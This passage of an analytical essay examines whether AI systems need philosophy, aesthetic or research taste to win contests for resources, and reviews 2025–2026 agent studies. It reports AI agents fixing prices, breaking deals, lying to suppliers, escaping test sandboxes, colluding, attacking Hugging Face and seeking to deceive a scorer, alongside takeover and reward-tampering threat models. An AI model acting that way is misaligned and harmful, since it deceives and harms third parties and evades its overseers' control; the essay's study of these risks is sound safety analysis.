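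Developers can also try to remove the incentive. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend building agents that judge the future by their current reward rule, like the machine that kept wanting paperclips when it could have switched to pebbles. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. The bank-balance system's goal would then be for the company to have money, and changing the screen wouldn't achieve it. But such a system needs an accurate model. The paper's example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair.

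De Blanc points out that a goal defined by observations can survive any change of theory, because the possible observations stay the same. Developers therefore have to choose between a goal that invites tampering and one that may stop making sense when the system learns more.

The bank-balance system would lose real resources by confusing money with a number only if it neglected the actual money. If it displayed a fortune but stopped paying its electricity bill, it would soon be switched off. To avoid this, it has to foresee the consequences of not paying, but it doesn't have to decide what wealth really is. People have no general solution to this confusion either. Companies deceive themselves with flattering figures, and some go bankrupt, but many do well enough by using auditors and regularly checking their cash.

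### Does lasting control take a person?

The physicist David Deutsch has a broader reason to doubt that a machine without human-like understanding could stay ahead of people. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people have so much power over their surroundings because they can create explanations. Evolution creates knowledge too, such as the cuckoo's trick, but that knowledge is useful only in conditions like those that produced it. Good explanations apply much more widely, which is how astronomers could work out why stars shine without visiting one.

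Deutsch thinks a mind that can create explanations in this open-ended way can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. He calls such a mind a universal explainer and counts it as a person, whether it is made of cells or silicon.

This suggests an argument about control of resources. If an AI took the hospital's computers, people would keep inventing ways to get them back. Nobody could train the AI for methods that didn't exist yet, so it would have to create knowledge as fast as its opponents did. Only a universal explainer can do that without limit. A machine that isn't a person might therefore win once, but people would eventually find something it couldn't deal with.

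KataGo's history gives this argument some support. Its developers trained it against the attacks they knew about, and it lost to new ones.

A universal explainer can take control of resources without solving the philosophical problems in this section. People gained control of most of the planet's land, water and large animals without a theory of embedded agency or an agreed answer to Newcomb's problem. They needed to know about crops, metals, weapons and each other. This history is compatible with Deutsch's view, since people are his main example of universal explainers. But it suggests that the ability to create explanations matters much more in a contest for resources than having good explanations of the self or of rational choice.

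History is weaker evidence about machines than about people. People developed their rules of thumb over a very long time, without being able to copy themselves or edit their own minds. A machine that can do both might need better rules, or might damage the ones it has. But the people opposing it wouldn't have solutions to these problems either.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "new knowledge" to "new knowledge without limit". An AI needs to solve only the problems its opponents actually create, and it may not need explanations to do so. Bacteria evolved resistance to penicillin without any explanation of how the drug works. An AI might simulate a million variations of a plan and find one that works, but never know why. It could also pay people to work out explanations, although it would then depend on their cooperation.

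Even if Deutsch is right, the hospital may not be safe. An AI that was a universal explainer couldn't understand anything that was permanently beyond us, but it might think a thousand times faster. If a lawsuit took three years to reach trial, the AI would have the equivalent of 3,000 years to prepare. Deutsch could reply that people would use the same technology to think faster, but they might not have it in time.

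### Will capable systems be good at philosophy anyway?

Even if success doesn't require philosophical skill, the systems that succeed might have it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire it by default. He focuses on what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Much of it consists of extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether our moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs. An AI better than people at everything will be better at this too, so a superintelligence would know how we would extend our ethics to new cases.

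Carlsmith worries more about whether an AI would reason that way. He thinks some questions, especially in ethics, may have no objectively correct answer. In that case, the methods people would endorse depend on contingent facts about human psychology, and an AI might not adopt them just because it was intelligent. Training it to do so could be difficult, because no experiment shows whether a philosophical answer is right.

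His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI could often predict exactly how someone would respond to different phrasings of a question. To avoid manipulating her, it would have to decide which phrasings were fair. It might not be able to ask her, since her answer could depend on how it asked. This takes a subtle understanding of manipulation. An AI that only wanted her to sell the hospital's computers would have a much easier task, because it would just have to find words that persuaded her.

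Carlsmith thinks that some philosophical mistakes could do permanent damage, including mistakes about decision theory that affect how AIs behave in conflicts and negotiations. But he doesn't think that every philosophical mistake would be a disaster. People make them constantly and still get by, and it doesn't take sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives.

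Bentham's Bulldog is less confident that philosophical skill will come by default. People became able to do philosophy because they became good at reasoning, although evolution never selected them for philosophy. The same might happen with AI. But reasoning may only make a system's beliefs more consistent, and a system that starts from bad assumptions could end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

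Wei Dai is more worried. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he asks what happens if AIs become more competent than people in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted. He thinks it would probably be too late by then to stop the transition to advanced AI. Human philosophers give slow and expensive feedback, and since they disagree with each other, many of them must be wrong. An AI could also seem good at philosophy while missing important parts of it. He later added that people might still manage to pause if the AIs realized they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications. He expects AIs to lack this strategic competence by default too, though he thinks it may be somewhat easier to give them than philosophical competence.

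Dai's fear makes sense only if a system can become very powerful without being good at philosophy. Carlsmith could accept this for systems short of superintelligence, since he says AI may become good at philosophy later than we need it to. A powerful system that is bad at philosophy might easily take over the hospital's computers, then give them up to the first rival that could predict how it responds to threats.

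## Does success require aesthetic appreciation?

The bank-balance system can't enjoy a song. Whether this would put it at a disadvantage in a contest depends on which part of aesthetic appreciation we mean. People enjoy beautiful things and judge which things are beautiful. Some people, especially mathematicians and physicists, also use a sense of elegance to decide which ideas to pursue.

If the system bought a record company, it would have to predict which songs people will like, but it wouldn't have to like them itself, just as it could predict a judge's sense of fairness without sharing it. Being able to judge beauty as people do would help it a lot in selling music but very little in selling electricity. Enjoying the songs wouldn't increase sales, and the system would earn less if it stopped work to listen. A sense of elegance seems more useful, because a system that has to invent something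 to win can't try every idea, and elegance could help it choose which ones to try.

### Could a love of art be a handicap?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that a love of art could become a competitive disadvantage. He imagined minds that run on computers, copy themselves and compete for resources. Some spend part of their earnings on art, humour and play, while others put everything into work and growth. If these pleasures no longer earn back what is spent on them, the second group will own a growing share of the world's resources, even if it never attacks anyone.

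Suppose art lovers and minds that only work both earn a 10% return each year, but the art lovers spend a tenth of it on concerts, so their wealth grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the workers will own 2.5 times as much after a century and about 96 times as much after five centuries. Among programs that could double their numbers every month, the 96-fold gap would appear in under eight years if the art lovers still gave up a tenth of their growth.

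Art takes a lot of time and effort, but people may have evolved to make it because it was a useful signal to potential mates. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller notes that ornaments in other species almost always result from mate choice, and usually indicate good health, good brains and good genes. *Aesthetic fitness* (Miller, 2001) suggests that human art evolved in the same way. A fine carving takes steady hands and spare time, so somebody who is ill or starving would struggle to make one. If this is right, art was useful because people couldn't inspect each other's genes. Programs might be able to show their quality more easily, by letting others read their source code.

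The psychologist Steven Pinker defends a rival view in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He calls music "auditory cheesecake", a treat that people invented to stimulate abilities they had evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech. On this view, music itself never had to help people survive or reproduce. Miller's theory has some trouble explaining why children draw and sing long before they look for mates, and Pinker has to explain why natural selection didn't eliminate a habit that takes so much time and energy. Neither theory implies that a machine would have to enjoy art to compete. But if Pinker is right, a liking for patterns may come with the ability to find them, at least in brains like ours.

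Bostrom's argument fails if the competitors can't or don't need to compete so hard. Art lovers who start with a huge lead could keep spending resources on concerts for a very long time. Those who deal with human customers and voters may recover the resources they spend on art, because art teaches them what moves people. Bostrom also thought that a singleton, a single power with no serious rivals, could stop the process by restraining the minds that care only about growth.

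An AI that loves art could also work as hard as anyone until it had beaten its rivals, and build the concert halls afterwards. So a love of beauty needn't prevent an AI from taking control of resources, just as it hasn't prevented people from doing so. Even an AI that didn't wait would be at little disadvantage in a short contest, since the art lovers in the example are less than 1% behind after one year.

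### Curiosity and boredom without the feelings

Taste also helps people decide when to stop doing the same thing. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal that helps an organism choose between keeping a familiar option and searching for a better one. Mathematicians study this choice by imagining a row of slot machines. *Exploration-Exploitation problems* explains that the player has a limited number of attempts and must balance trying new machines against using what earlier attempts revealed.

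The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked since the early 1990s on giving machines an artificial form of curiosity. In his theory, a system tries to store everything it has observed in as few bits as possible. When it discovers a pattern, it can store the same observations more briefly, and it rewards itself for the bits it saves:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

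Suppose a shop's sales records take up 8,000 bits. The system learns that sales rise on paydays, which lets it compress the records to 7,400 bits, so it gets a reward of 600. The next day, the same records give no reward because they contain nothing new, which corresponds to boredom. A blank wall gives no reward because the system can already describe it very briefly. Random static also gives none, because no amount of study will shorten its description. The reward therefore draws the system towards patterns that it hasn't yet learned but can learn.

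Schmidhuber uses the same idea to explain beauty. He proposes that the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one an observer can describe in the fewest bits, given what the observer already knows. A thing is interesting while the observer is still finding shorter ways to describe it. This may explain why a tune grows dull after a hundred hearings, though it leaves out much of what people love in music. A machine could follow this rule without feeling anything.

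An AI might not even need to feel boredom to succeed. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. But he denies that every rational agent would have it. People want to get bored with replaying one level of a video game, even if its colours change, and they don't want to get bored with breathing. An agent without these feelings could calculate when exploring would help it achieve its goals.

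For example, suppose the bank-balance system rents out a server for $5 a day. A new customer would pay either $1 or $8 a day, with equal probability, and the system would find out which after one day. It could then go back to the old customer.

| Days left | Keep the old customer | Try the new one, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $4.50 |
| 2 | $10 | $11 |
| 10 | $50 | $63 |

With ten days left, trying the new customer is equally likely to bring in $80 or $46 ($1 on the first day, then $5 a day for nine days). The average is $63, compared with $50 for staying, so the system should try. With one day left, it should stay where it is, because it would have no time to use what it learned. The calculation doesn't involve any feeling of curiosity. A system that rewarded itself for learning might try the new customer on the last day too, and lose 50 cents on average.

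The same method applies to unlikely gains and to dangerous experiments. With a hundred days left, the new customer would be worth trying even if the chance of $8 were only 2%. But if a bad customer would also wreck the server, trying the new one with ten days left would bring in only $40.50 on average, so the system should not try it. In a contest with people, many experiments carry this kind of risk. For example, a bank that catches the system testing its fraud checks may close the account.

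The calculation does need a list of options and a probability for each. A scientist looking for a new drug or a new theorem has neither. There are far too many ideas to evaluate one by one, so she needs a way to ignore most of them. This is the best reason to think an optimizer might need taste.

### Beauty as a guide in mathematics and physics

The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued in *Science and Method* (1908) that somebody without a sense of beauty could never be a real discoverer. In his view, anyone can combine known facts in countless ways, but almost all of the combinations are worthless. He thought that the mind tries many of them unconsciously, and that those that reach awareness are mostly the ones we find beautiful.

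The physicist Paul Dirac similarly wrote in 1963 that beauty in one's equations mattered more than having them fit experiment. His 1928 equation for the electron led him to predict a particle that nobody had seen, and Carl Anderson found it in 1932.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thinks this confidence has led her field astray. In *Lost in Math* (2018), she describes how theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find many new particles. They had little evidence for these particles, but supersymmetry, the theory that predicted them, seemed too elegant to be wrong. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 and none of the others. Beauty has misled scientists before. Johannes Kepler tried to fit the planets' orbits to a set of nested regular solids, years before he found that the orbits were ellipses.

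Someone who defends beauty as a guide to theories could reply that it only has to improve the odds of success. If one elegant theory in twenty succeeds, compared with one ugly theory in a thousand, physicists should keep testing elegant ones even though most fail. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind. People remember Dirac's equation and forget most of the beautiful theories that failed.

The philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had. This would explain both the successes and the failures of their taste, because taste formed by experience works until the field moves on to problems of a different kind. If he is right, a machine could acquire a working equivalent by learning from successes and failures. AlphaZero already has one for chess, in the network that directs its search to promising moves, and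 we don't need to assume that it finds those moves beautiful.

But AlphaZero had millions of clear results to learn from. Scientific research produces few clear results, and some take decades, so a machine may struggle to learn the same kind of judgement about research.

### Research taste

AI researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it, defines it as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It includes choosing which problem to work on and how to approach it. *TastyBench* argues that taste matters because it lets researchers learn more from the same computing power. If one laboratory gets a useful result from every tenth experiment and another from every fiftieth, the first gets five times as many useful results from the same computers.

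Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents have enough aesthetic appreciation to do research on their own. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the character of the data going into a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and further money for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a top conference.

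The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and the authors said that these resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results and abandoned the ideas within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer that the team had supplied never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than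 half of the $3,000 unspent.

The team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's software for running agents. The model made better use of real data but again failed to produce anything new. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. But some of the failures don't depend on anyone's opinion. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, and an agent that stops after another rejection with most of its money left has misjudged its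 situation.

The agents mistook a weak test for a strong one, and they didn't start again when the evidence gave them reason to. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to blame a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion. These mistakes don't look like failures to appreciate beauty, because a person with no ear for music could avoid all of them.

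### Whose taste is the standard?

A larger test suggests that machines choose plausible topics more easily than good methods. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let six language models search the research literature up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas overlapped with those of the papers only 18% as much as the papers' ideas overlapped with one another. The proposals matched the papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. The papers also matched one another less often on the approach, but the proposals almost never matched a paper's approach.

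A low match could mean that the machines had found good ideas that people missed. Eleven reviewers tested this by reading 192 documents, half of them machine proposals and half human papers, without being told which was which. They rated the proposals only about 4 points out of 100 lower than the papers for presentation, but 20 points lower for chance of success. Proposals that resembled no human paper were rated least likely to succeed. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so better models might close some of the gap.

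The same data show that agreeing with people is different from having good ideas. Meta's Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model and got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers gave it an overall rating of 47, close to the 49 they gave the human papers. These figures are rough because the review included only 16 proposals from each model. But a system trying to win a contest needs ideas that work, whether or not a human researcher would have had them.

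Researchers also often disagree with one another. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. After discussion, and after the team had kept only confident judgements with a clear gap in scores, it rose to 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. On those pairs, Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, more than any other model, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either side had had enough time to form a considered opinion.

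In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) showed eight models a project's results and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. The models chose the authors' step in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the pairs, where random choice would give 25%. In a small pilot, people who saw each pair in only one order chose the authors' step 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A crude rule of picking the step whose wording was closer to the project's description would have matched the authors' choice on 80% of the pairs, which makes it doubtful that agreement with the authors measures anything as deep as taste.

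### Can a machine learn it from records?

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use the verdict of a whole community as their standard. They draw on the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and suggest that citations record that verdict in science. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and rewarded language models for picking the more cited paper in each pair. Training raised the most accurate model's rate of correct picks from 70% to 83%, and it did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended.

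They then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model writes several ideas at a time, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. For example, an idea that wins against three of the four others earns 0.75. The process doesn't require the models to enjoy an idea, but it depends on many human decisions about what to cite.

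Citations are a doubtful measure of quality because, as Trehan and Chopra object, they partly reflect a laboratory's fame or a journal's prestige. A system could learn what becomes popular without learning what is true, which would help the owner of a record company more than the inventor of a new drug. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge soundness, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals that expert reviewers had scored for it. According to Zhong and colleagues, models on this kind of test rate unsound ideas as sound.

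Anthropic has evidence that its models' judgement is improving. Its report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had done better. It favoured the best model of November 2025 51% of the time and the best of April 2026 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, the figures can't show that the models have better judgement than its staff, but they are more informative about the change over those five months.

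### How much would poor taste cost?

Anthropic also argues that AI research may need less taste than people suppose. It says great new ideas come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. In one Anthropic project, AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no score to improve, so they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

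How much a lack of aesthetic appreciation would hurt an AI in a contest with people depends on how it plans to win. If it needs a new technology, like the AI in Yudkowsky's story that designs tiny machines from proteins, a month spent defending a failed idea gives its opponents another month to find the AI. It could hire scientists, but it would then have to tell good ones from bad ones, the same difficulty the money-earning system had with lawyers. If it only has to outbid the hospital for some computers, it may not need to discover anything.

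The bank-balance system does at least have a score, the balance. But the balance is a poor signal for learning to do research, because a project that will pay off in five years and one that never will both look like the same monthly expense.

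## What do the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Researchers have given real AI agents almost the same instruction as the imaginary bank-balance system. These agents are language models connected to tools such as email or a web browser. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether agents could earn money, break into networks, persuade people and learn unfamiliar games. In July 2026, some agents broke out of a test and attacked a real company.

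### A vending machine business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version of a business simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. An agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Some suppliers are hostile, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

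In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly eight times as much.

In another version, several agents run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices when they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

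Opus 5 also broke the most agreements. It broke 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned its deal with Kimi K3 and said nothing for a week while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It lied to suppliers about having better offers and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds.

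Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a similar plan by an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The model planned to sell stock to a competitor, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale. The agents' goal concerned only a balance, but they tried to gain power over other firms because that would help them raise the balance. Such behaviour isn't inevitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors, and that the company found no deception or power-seeking. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Its restraint may be the reason, but one comparison can't show this because the models differ in other ways too.

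It is also unclear how well a simulation predicts an agent's behaviour in a real business. Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 behaved deceptively less often than its other recent models. An agent might lie to a supplier only because it thinks it is playing a game. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

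### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic named Claudius. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, said that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, take notes and chat with customers.

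Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a shop. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. After this first trial, Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop.

A second trial used better models and tools and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business was making a profit by December 2025, but people could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal mistakes and tended to be too friendly to customers.

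Claudius was trained on far more text about retailing than the people who tricked it had read. Its weakness resembles KataGo's, since customers with no special skill could keep trying until something worked. But the employees were partly playing, the stakes were tiny, and these models are older than the ones that fixed prices in 2026. A company could also protect an agent like this with a simple rule against selling below cost.

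### Taking over a simulated network

The bank-balance system might try to steal computing power instead of earning the money to rent it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests part of this ability with "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. According to one summary of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

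In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. The improvement could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

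The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulated network in the April test had no active defenders or security monitoring. A real company could notice the intruder at step 10, disconnect the machines and call the police. The test therefore shows that an agent can carry out a long technical plan, but not that the agent could keep what it had taken.

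An agent would be harder to remove if it could copy itself to computers that its owners didn't control. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides this task into parts, such as renting computers, copying a model's files and keeping a copy running. Models at the time could do many of the parts in simplified conditions, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. AISI did not think they could yet replicate themselves in the real world. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agent that can do each part separately might still fail to do them in sequence while cloud companies and its developer tried to stop it.

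### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

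The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
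| AI without those limits | About 13.9 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

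So the AI seems to have beaten the experts by saying more, without necessarily having deeper insight into its listeners. However, the restricted AI still matched coached champions, which it probably could not have done without being good at predicting which arguments people find convincing. It may have learned to do this from the vast amount of human argument in its training text.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6, they gave 21.3 pence more on average than people who had discussed something else. Professional canvassers raised donations by only 6.6 pence, although their firm had spent years collecting for the same charity.

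Most of the effect on opinions then faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

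A brief effect might be enough for the bank-balance system to get one signature on a contract. It would be less useful for keeping a government's support for years, unless the system could talk to the same people repeatedly. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with a stranger, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. A hospital director might close the chat after the first message, or ask a lawyer to check the AI's claims.

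### Games without instructions

AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, but an agent in a contest has to work out how its surroundings respond. The ARC-AGI-3 test measures this ability in a simple form by putting an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, build a model of the game and use it to plan. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and says people can solve all of them.

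ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and left it to choose which notes to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations.

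TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widespread comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the older model's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is of 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

GPT-6 Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation. In a separate setup that let it write code, it played a maze game by programming a model of how the patrols moved and checking its predictions against what happened. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These results are evidence against the idea that machines can succeed only where they have practised millions of times.

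The games are much simpler than a dispute over a hospital's computers. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is a fixed way to win. ARC Prize says the test does not represent the complexity of the real world and doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. The difference between the two scores suggests that even a very capable model can lose track of what it has learned when it has to manage its own notes.

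### Work that agents don't finish

Agents do worse on many ordinary tasks than these results might suggest. In mid-2026, Claude Opus 5 led a test of computer automation but completed only 26.2% of the tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It also led a test of business workflows, with 43.5%. In November 2026 results from Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40% of 30 Android programming tasks, plus or minus 16 percentage points, but on average it got 81% of the way to a solution.

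The value of an almost finished task depends on the task. A program that lacks one feature may still be useful, but a theft fails if the bank traces the money, even if every earlier step went perfectly. People can also help an agent finish a program, but a system acting against its owners couldn't ask them for help. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had the related weakness of misjudging whether their own evidence was good.

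Small errors also accumulate over a long plan. Suppose an agent must get every step right and its errors are independent. To finish a 32-step attack 60% of the time, it has to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time. At that rate, it would complete a plan ten times as long only 0.6% of the time. This estimate may be too pessimistic because real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, although in a contest their opponents would also add new steps.

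### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well an agent can exploit flaws in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found ways to contact one another and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

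METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

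Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they started looking for ways to deceive it.

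METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. Either way, the attack was pointless. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

The agents misunderstood their own situation, and this made things worse for Hugging Face. If they had known how OpenAI would score them, they would have had little reason to attack anyone. So we can't assume that a system is safer because it understands its circumstances poorly.

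The agents gained access to many computers but never secured lasting control of them. They were running on OpenAI's machines. Many runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified, and activity then fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. Other agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19, when a security alert led the company to investigate.

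People could have stopped them earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in July didn't understand its significance.

### Was it a narrow goal spreading into the world?

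The incident resembles Omohundro's story about the chess robot that robs banks. The agents had a narrow task, and they sought passwords, computers and helpers that seemed useful for it. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. A reader of a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the investigators suggests that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do it.

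That explanation doesn't easily account for the agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR found that "recruiters" often approached agents that had little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. That might have removed any reason to refuse for an agent that cared only about its own score, but it wouldn't have given the agent a reason to help. These agents may have wanted the group to pass, or they may just have tended to help other agents in general.

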